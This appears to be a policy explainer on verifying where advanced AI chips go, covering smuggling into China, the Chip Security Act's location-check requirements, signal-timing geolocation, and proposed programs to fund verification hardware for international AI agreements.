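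BIS looks for smuggling with trade data, license records, intelligence, tips from companies and visits to foreign buyers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them could divert it. US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices can expose a smuggling route, but BIS also wants to know where chips are years after delivery.

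### How many chips have reached China?

Smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate cited in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). If these chips all matched those in the opening example and worked together, they would pass the limit of 10²⁵ operations in about 15 hours, but they are probably scattered among many buyers.

The estimate is very uncertain. Indictments and news reports have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which give a minimum for the total. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security have built statistical models to estimate it, but they have to guess how much smuggling is undetected. For example, if investigators had found 50,000 chips, the total would be 100,000 with half of the smuggling undetected and 500,000 with 90% undetected.

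Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence" of it (The Wire China, *To Track or Not to Track*). On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

### The Chip Security Act

A bipartisan group in Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make exporters verify where their chips go. The details here come from *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version offered in June for the annual defense bill, and the final text may differ.

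The act would cover AI chips for data centers, and computers containing them, that already fall under certain export-control categories. It leaves out ordinary central processors, network switches and every chip located in the United States. Each exported chip would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted it to a country such as China. The Commerce Department could accept several kinds:

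- periodic inspections or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic statements by an American or other approved company that all the chips are accounted for, if the company keeps continuous and secure control of them
- location checks that time a signal between the chip and a trusted server
- other methods that give "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

The second option is a company's word about its chips, not a remote attestation signed by the chip itself.

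| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 210 days after enactment | The department reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to require and on useful research |
| 270 days | It proposes regulations |
| 1 year | It issues the final rule, and exported chips must have a mechanism |
| 2 years, then annually for three years | It reports on possible improvements |
| Up to 2 years after each of those assessments | It may require the improved mechanisms |

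The first requirement would create little demand for new hardware because it is limited to techniques that are feasible on the day the act becomes law. The act also doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch or any physical change to a chip for location checks. The department could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American companies and the department met several other conditions.

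The later studies are more promising for treaty verification. The department would have to examine ways to prevent tampering and unauthorized use, and estimate the cost of defeating each method on a large scale. Petrie and Aarne could not estimate that cost for secure enclosures. Where necessary, the department would also have to support research on threat models and provenance, two subjects that NIST already works on. But it would not have to require the stronger mechanisms it studied.

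Rehman (2026) reports in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 extended the original bill's deadline for the first mechanisms from 180 days to one year and no longer obliged the department to require the improved ones. Rehman, who has no legal training, also points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an operator who knew the schedule could move chips before the inspectors arrived.

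As of early December 2026, the act is close to passing but is not law. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House had passed its version of the defense bill by mid-October. Congressional leaders then agreed to attach the act and two other chip-export bills to the final version. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on December 3. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (R Street Institute, 2026) objects that attaching the act to the defense bill limits debate on it.

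### Timing a signal

NIST's earlier geolocation prototype reported a location that an administrator had entered. A delay-based check measures how long a chip takes to answer, which limits how far away it can be. Suppose an exporter says that a chip is in Singapore:

1. Before the sale, the manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip and records the matching public key.
2. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place in Singapore, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a timer.
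3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the timer and checks the signature.
5. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds traveling each way, so the chip is no farther away than

5 ms × 200 km/ms = 1,000 km.

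The nearest large part of China, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 km from Singapore. A signal sent from Singapore through fiber would take at least 20 milliseconds to reach a chip there and return. Even by radio, which travels at nearly 300 km per millisecond, the round trip would take more than 13 milliseconds.

An operator can delay an answer to make a chip look farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore describes the method as harder to fool than GPS, though less precise. It also concludes that companies could probably add the method through software alone, at fairly low cost.

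A chip in a permitted location can also fail the test, because signals rarely travel in a straight line and every millisecond the chip takes to sign its reply adds 100 km to the maximum distance. These delays matter most near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in China. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, but some sites would still need an inspection.

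A smuggler could also extract the chip's key and put it into a computer in Singapore, which would answer location checks while the chip worked in China. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by its physical characteristics instead of a stored key. Their method recognized individual GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but the tests were small.

### CSET's comparison of methods

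Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the most detailed recent study of these checks in October 2026. Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote it with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. The study compared physical, mail and video inspections, as well as inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation included GPS, methods that infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to, and the signal timing described above.

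They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria. The rest were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

The CSET researchers then compared those two methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. The researchers chose the range of scenarios, but a result that holds across all of them doesn't depend on one doubtful cost estimate. They still recommend inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results.

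Feldgoise said that signal timing has "serious limitations". It would give BIS leads to investigate and force smugglers to spend money on evading it, but he considers it impossible to know how much smuggling the expense would deter. A chip that never responds may be in China, in a warehouse or broken. Avellar notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the method reveals little about chips in transit or storage.

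### Is the technology ready?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the act in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the act and used to design chips as a physicist, says, however, that Nvidia's representatives reacted to the idea of chip tracking with "yeah, of course we can do this." He described their reaction in a November interview with MIT Technology Review, which Newsroom America summarized in *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

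Foster supports the act, but other evidence makes this account plausible. CAIS Action Fund, which also supports the act, quotes an Nvidia statement that software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop" and says prototypes already run on H100s. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said Nvidia had deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. He told senators at the hearing that some customers and countries might not accept the software.

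The industry association has a stronger argument when it says the requirements are untested. A prototype shows that a chip can answer a timed challenge, but not how often the check would wrongly flag honest buyers if a million chips used it, or how soon smugglers would learn to defeat it. CAIS Action Fund replies that trade groups are asking for proof at global scale while opposing the deployment that could provide it. The department could answer part of the association's objection by starting with a few countries, since the act lets it vary the requirements by region.

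### What a treaty could reuse

An exporter's system for tracking chips would include several parts that an inspector also needs.

| Part | Use under a treaty | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| A key in each chip | Identify declared accelerators | Protect the key from a state that can open the chip |
| Signed answers to fresh challenges | Detect recordings and stand-ins | Add evidence about firmware and computation |
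| Landmark servers | Check that a chip is near its declared site | Let both sides run servers |
| A register of chips | Compare declared chips with exports | Share it, and include chips the act exempts |

Each side would have to allow for false timings from the other's landmark servers. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), designed partly for blockchain networks, addresses a similar problem. It adds signatures to ordinary delay measurements and can still work when a large fraction of the participants are dishonest.

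The register might be the most useful part. The June text allows the Commerce Department to record the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory, partly because a later treaty could use it. If records began in 2027, inspectors in 2032 could look up where five years of American exports had gone instead of reconstructing it from old invoices.

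But the register would omit chips inside the United States, so China could not use it to check American data centers. It would probably also omit chips that Chinese companies make for their own market. For a treaty, both countries would have to declare those chips separately.

Smugglers would also test the technology under realistic conditions, since a single shipment can be worth millions of dollars. Designers could learn from the smugglers' successes which keys leak and which checks are easy to fool. However, BIS might keep that information secret, and a smuggling ring has fewer resources than a state, so a chip that withstands smugglers might not withstand a government.

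Location checks would not show an inspector what a chip is doing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The GPU would pass the check in either case. Scott raised a similar problem at the December hearing, citing reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

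The act could eventually lead to research on this problem. The department's first study would have to cover illegally "accessed" chips as well as diverted ones, and its later studies would cover unauthorized use. A way to detect forbidden remote customers would be a step toward detecting forbidden training runs. But the requirement due after one year applies only to diversion.

Unlike a treaty, export control doesn't need China's consent. The United States can impose conditions because buyers want chips that American companies design. In July, Beijing denounced the three chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Chinese officials already suspected American chips of containing backdoors, and might reject a treaty device that used the same keys and servers as US export checks.

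Foster plans to go further than the act by introducing a bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU. The chip would have to verify the license before it could connect. This would increase demand for secure hardware, because a smuggler would have to defeat the license check to use the chip at all. A treaty could use similar licenses if several states had to sign them, as with flexHEG updates.

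## What government programs for AI chip verification have been proposed?

Export controls may lead to better keys and location checks on AI chips, but they give companies little reason to build a trustworthy way to measure computation. Several researchers have therefore asked governments to pay for verification hardware directly, though no government seems to have agreed so far.

### Working through existing agencies

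The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published two sets of proposals in 2024. The first, *Secure, Governable Chips*, asked the White House to set up a working group led by NIST, with staff from the defense, energy and intelligence agencies. The group would try to get "on-chip governance mechanisms" into every data-center AI chip under export control. CNAS expected chip companies to do most of the research and estimated this would take them 18 months to four years.

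The government would reward chip companies with access to foreign markets instead of grants. For example, the Commerce Department could promise not to extend export controls to new countries if a company built certain security features into its chips. NIST would coordinate research that outsiders could do, such as work on tamper-proof enclosures. Testing would begin with a public prize for finding flaws in AI chips already on sale.

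In December 2024, CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* named the programs that could fund work on AI chip verification. Most have since become less promising.

| Program | What CNAS wanted from it | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| National Semiconductor Technology Center | A funding call or "grand challenge" for secure mechanisms | The Commerce Department canceled its operator's award in 2025 |
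| National Advanced Packaging Manufacturing Program | Tamper-proof casings | Its awards have mostly stalled |
| DARPA | Risky early research | Its 2026 program AI Forge leaves out verification between states |
| Microelectronics Commons | Early prototypes | It has funded several small projects on related military hardware |
| NIST | Standards and coordination | The working group does not seem to exist |

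The Microelectronics Commons has come closest to what CNAS wanted. In April 2025, the Department of Defense listed a $4.8 million project called GUARD, led by Northrop Grumman, which pairs an Nvidia GPU with a separate root of trust. The root of trust checks whether the surroundings are safe before letting the GPU process critical information. A guarantee processor that could block its accelerator would work similarly. GUARD is meant to advance from technology readiness level (TRL) 2 or 3 to TRL 5. The Army Research Laboratory also has $600,000 to improve a printable silicon ink that physically destroys electronics when someone tampers with them.

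These projects are for military equipment that an enemy might capture, so they have to consider an attacker who physically holds the device. A treaty verifier's threat model is therefore closer to theirs than to a cloud company's. But the projects still protect the device's owner, and nothing in their descriptions would let the owner prove to a foreign government what the GPU had computed.

### A prototype for $30 million

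Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple proposed a dedicated flexHEG program in a 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP). The program would spend about $30 million over three years to bring the main parts of the design to TRL 5 to 6, the stage at which a prototype works in a realistic environment.

The program would leave the finished product to companies, which would build their own versions from open specifications. Its engineers would consult cloud companies, AI developers and chipmakers throughout, and later work with them on practical matters such as energy use, speed and maintenance.

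Ammann and Dalrymple want the hardware to prove claims about AI models, such as that a model passed a safety test, without revealing the models. They also want outside researchers to be able to examine the whole design, and the design to be flexible enough to check rules that governments haven't thought of yet.

The essay is mainly about commercial users. Ammann and Dalrymple compare AI developers to people selling used cars before the odometer, when buyers had no good way to tell how far a car had traveled. A trusted meter would similarly help honest developers sell their models to cautious customers. They argue that no company has the right mix of skills and incentives to build one, or would build one in time for the data centers going up over the next few years.

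Ammann and Dalrymple suggest two ways to organize the work. The first is a DARPA-style program, in which several teams compete and try different approaches at the same time. The second is a focused research organization, a single body, usually a nonprofit, whose full-time staff pursue one technical goal for a limited period. Governments, private donors or both can fund such an organization. Ammann and Dalrymple reject the more usual method of giving unconnected grants to university groups because they expect it would produce slow and scattered work.

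At this budget, the choice between one organization and several competing teams makes a large difference. Suppose each team needs a $3 million rack of current accelerators and an engineer costs $300,000 a year. Four competing teams would spend $12 million on racks, and the other $18 million would pay for only five engineers per team over three years. A single organization with one rack could employ 30. Five engineers could hardly cover chip design, firmware, cryptography, cooling and tamper detection, so a single organization looks better unless manufacturers lend the racks. However, a single organization would put all the money into one design, and rival states might want to compare several independent designs.

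### The Institute for Progress's larger plan

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The Institute for Progress responded in August with 23 recommendations, six of them about verification technology. It says that, even by an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on the technical side of verification.

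The Institute for Progress's main proposal is an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by industry and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The consortium would decide what its members want to verify and by when, plan the research, award grants and advise diplomats. Philanthropists could fund it without any government role, but the institute thinks that AI companies may cooperate closely only if the government leads, and that the government is best placed to say which limits it might negotiate.

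The consortium would also set up shared testbeds. Researchers struggle to get advanced hardware, since a rack can cost over $3 million and an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. AI and cloud companies would donate equipment, which researchers could tamper with and even break.

Small prizes would go to anyone who solved a well-defined problem, such as identifying training from power data when the operator is trying to disguise it, or making zero-knowledge proofs faster. ZPrize, an earlier series of industry-funded contests, paid out more than $4 million and sped up some of this cryptography by 2.3 to 11.3 times on average, and by 150 times in one category. Even another 150-fold improvement would fall far short of the roughly 110,000-fold improvement needed to make proofs of a complete training run affordable.

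A larger contest would test complete verification systems:

1. AI companies and governments suggest rules that a future agreement might contain.
2. Teams from companies, national AI institutes or elsewhere submit their designs. Judges look for weaknesses on paper and choose the best.
3. Each chosen team gets a research budget and a cluster of less than 1 megawatt, enough for roughly 1,000 H100s, and runs real AI work on it.
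4. The teams make mock agreements with each other, for example to run finished models but not train new ones.
5. A team wins money if it breaks an agreement without getting caught, or proves that another team has broken one.

This would be a much harder test than most verification methods have faced. A team could try Kimpson's method of mixing training into the recordings that set a detector's alarm threshold, and its opponents would have to find a defense. The paper review is meant to cover attacks that a contest would probably miss, such as blackmailing an employee. The Institute for Progress concedes that no mock contest would match a state's best attackers.

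The consortium would then combine the parts in a fully verifiable data center to test whether they work together at a reasonable cost. Intelligence agencies would look for ways to evade the checks. The Institute for Progress gives no price for this center, but it cites a RAND estimate of $37–50 million for a small facility designed to protect AI models from theft and $277–345 million for a large one. The institute would keep the two kinds of facility separate, because verification equipment can give thieves more ways to break in.

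DARPA would run a program to build complete prototypes, while the National Science Foundation (NSF) would fund the underlying science. The NSF would not need new money from Congress because it has already set aside $1.5 billion over ten years for X-Labs, independent organizations that work on problems universities and companies can't easily solve. The Institute for Progress cites Vela, which it describes as a way to verify the 1963 nuclear test ban, as a precedent for the DARPA program. Vela actually began before that treaty, which makes it an even better precedent for starting now.

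Finally, intelligence agencies would use satellite images, infrared sensors, intercepted communications, human sources and chip sales records to look for large foreign data centers and try to learn how they are used. The agencies could start without another state's consent.

CAISI would struggle to lead this work with its current resources. The Institute for Progress wants it to have at least $84 million a year, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's funding at about $15 million, some of it a loan. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* calls CAISI's funding "precarious".

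### Nvidia, Britain and private donors

The US government could also hire Nvidia, the company that knows the most about AI accelerators, to develop verification hardware. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers a scenario in which the government has taken over the development of AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task. She recommends a separate verification project in one of the Energy Department's national laboratories, possibly Sandia. Nvidia would work under a defense contract, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to make the company prioritize it.

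Nvidia's design might be more secure because the company could build features into the accelerator that outsiders would have to attach. But China has already questioned Nvidia about backdoors, and an open design might reveal its trade secrets. The contract would also give Nvidia much influence over the rules its own products have to meet.

Tom Milton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (2026) proposes a verification team in the British government's AI Security Institute. The team would begin by reviewing existing projects, then award grants and hold joint experiments with AI companies and other governments in 2027. Milton estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million on technical research into verifying international AI agreements, so even a £10 million project would put Britain in the lead. He runs a company in the field and discloses that he would benefit.

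Milton also points to a British precedent. In 1988 and 1990, Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to see whether it could prove compliance without giving away secrets. Britain could run similar tests in its national AI data centers without waiting for another country to agree.

Private donors have started to pay for some of this research. In 2025, Longview Philanthropy invited proposals for chip verification hardware and planned to distribute $2 million to $10 million. It preferred devices that could work with existing Nvidia chips within one to five years. It was also considering a first grant of $2 million to $10 million for a focused research organization that would build working flexHEGs in two to three years. It offered to fund plans for a larger effort on tamper resistance, such as a DARPA program.

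That money could start the organization that Ammann and Dalrymple want, but it would cover at most a third of their budget. Donors also cannot order an intelligence agency to attack a prototype.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Who would run it | Budget | Duration | Main result | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 | NIST, DARPA and other existing agencies | Not stated | 18 months to 4 years for the chip companies' work | Secure features in exported AI chips | Export officials, and later treaty verifiers |
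| Ammann and Dalrymple, 2025 | A DARPA-style program or a focused research organization | About $30 million | 3 years | An open prototype at TRL 5–6 | AI companies, their customers and policymakers |
| Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025 | An Energy Department laboratory, with Nvidia | Not stated | Not stated | Methods and hardware for verifying treaties | The US government and its treaty partners |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | A consortium, DARPA, the NSF and intelligence agencies | No total given | Not stated | Testbeds, prizes and a verifiable data center | AI companies and governments |
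| Milton, 2026 | Britain's AI Security Institute | £10 million suggested | Joint experiments in 2027 | A research team and tested methods | Governments and AI developers |

No government seems to have formally responded to any of these proposals, though officials had shown some interest before most of them appeared. In October 2023, the US Commerce Department asked for ideas about hardware that could limit the training of large AI models and said it might exempt such chips from some export controls. In July 2024, according to CNAS, a Senate committee approved a bill requiring the department to report on whether on-chip mechanisms could help enforce those controls. Both steps were about exports, as is the Chip Security Act.

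### Would $30 million be enough?

Ammann and Dalrymple don't break down their figure, but it seems low compared with the budgets of other programs. DARPA's AISS had a budget of $75 million over four years, for design tools rather than a finished device. Defense One (2024) reports that DARPA was spending $78 million on OPTIMA, a program to develop more efficient AI chips, including $18.6 million for a single company. In 2025, two companies won a $45 million military contract just to speed up the connections between chips, according to Reuters' *Cerebras Systems, Ranovus win $45 million US military deal*.

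GUARD is much cheaper, at $4.8 million, and has a similar target of TRL 5. But it combines a commercial GPU with existing protection methods, and it doesn't have to count the GPU's operations or convince a hostile government.

Making an advanced chip would quickly use up the $30 million budget. Britain gave Arm £37.5 million to build the Morello prototype, even though Arm could start from one of its own processor designs. Designing an accelerator from scratch typically costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A team with $30 million would probably have to build its guarantee processor from FPGAs or on an older manufacturing process, attach it to existing accelerators, and spend much of the remaining money on the enclosure.

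Thirty million dollars could still be enough for a prototype at TRL 5 to 6, and it falls within Petrie and Aarne's estimate for adding flexHEG functions to existing machines. But a prototype made from FPGAs would not show whether rival states could check a custom-made guarantee processor for hardware Trojans, so a realistic plan would treat the $30 million as the cost of the first stage.

### Objections to a public program

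Civil-liberties critics might worry that a government would use verification hardware to spy on people or switch off their computers. CNAS cites the Clipper chip, which had built-in government access, as the example to avoid. It prefers systems in which the user makes a claim about a chip and the hardware lets someone else check it, so secret monitoring is unnecessary. A chip might also need a license that expires after a set time or amount of work, but CNAS does not want anyone to be able to shut it down remotely at will. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and would require several parties to approve any enforcement.

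These limits would help only as long as no single party could loosen them. CNAS lists it as an advantage that governments could have the features installed now and decide later how to use them, but a critic could reasonably see that as the danger. The flexibility that Ammann and Dalrymple want has the same drawback, so the rules on who can sign a firmware update may be the most important safeguard in the design.

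Cost is a more immediate concern for chipmakers. A research program would cost them little beyond donated hardware and some engineers' time, but putting the results into every accelerator could raise prices and delay new products. CNAS proposes rewarding them with access to export markets. That works only if the government still restricts exports that chipmakers want to make, and it has already approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Companies would also get some direct benefit, because tamper-resistant hardware would help protect their models from theft.

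Foreign governments may distrust technology funded by the Pentagon, and the Institute for Progress acknowledges that US involvement could reduce their confidence in it. Ideally, the institute says, other countries would take part in the research or at least be able to see it, but it considers speed more important than international support.

That is a questionable trade for hardware meant to convince a rival. If China rejected the finished design, the two countries would have to repeat much of the work. Open publication, as Ammann and Dalrymple propose, would let Chinese engineers examine the design and attack their own copies. Intelligence agencies are a harder problem, because an agency that found a flaw while testing the hardware might keep it secret and use it, and a rival would have to assume so. The sponsors could reduce this suspicion by inviting the other side to run its own tests.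 Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when they jointly tested ways to measure underground nuclear explosions for a treaty they had signed in 1974.

Engineers could also spend years building a meter of training computation before governments agree on what to limit, and governments could then decide that they care more about how companies use finished models. The consortium would partly address this risk by asking governments which rules are likely before it set its research goals. *Verification for International AI Governance* also gives a precedent for starting early, since researchers worked on nuclear verification at a large scale for many years before the United States and the Soviet Union relied on it in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

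Waiting also has a drawback, since governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably need large-scale inspections or have to shut data centers down, according to the Institute for Progress. The Oxford researchers estimate that a crash program could make a few important data centers verifiable in about one year, and a sturdier system covering more of them would take one to three years of intense effort. They think most of the necessary technology already exists and that getting rival states to install it together will be harder. A prototype would therefore be most useful if the sponsors also used it to practice that cooperation, for example by letting foreign inspectors check a working American data center.
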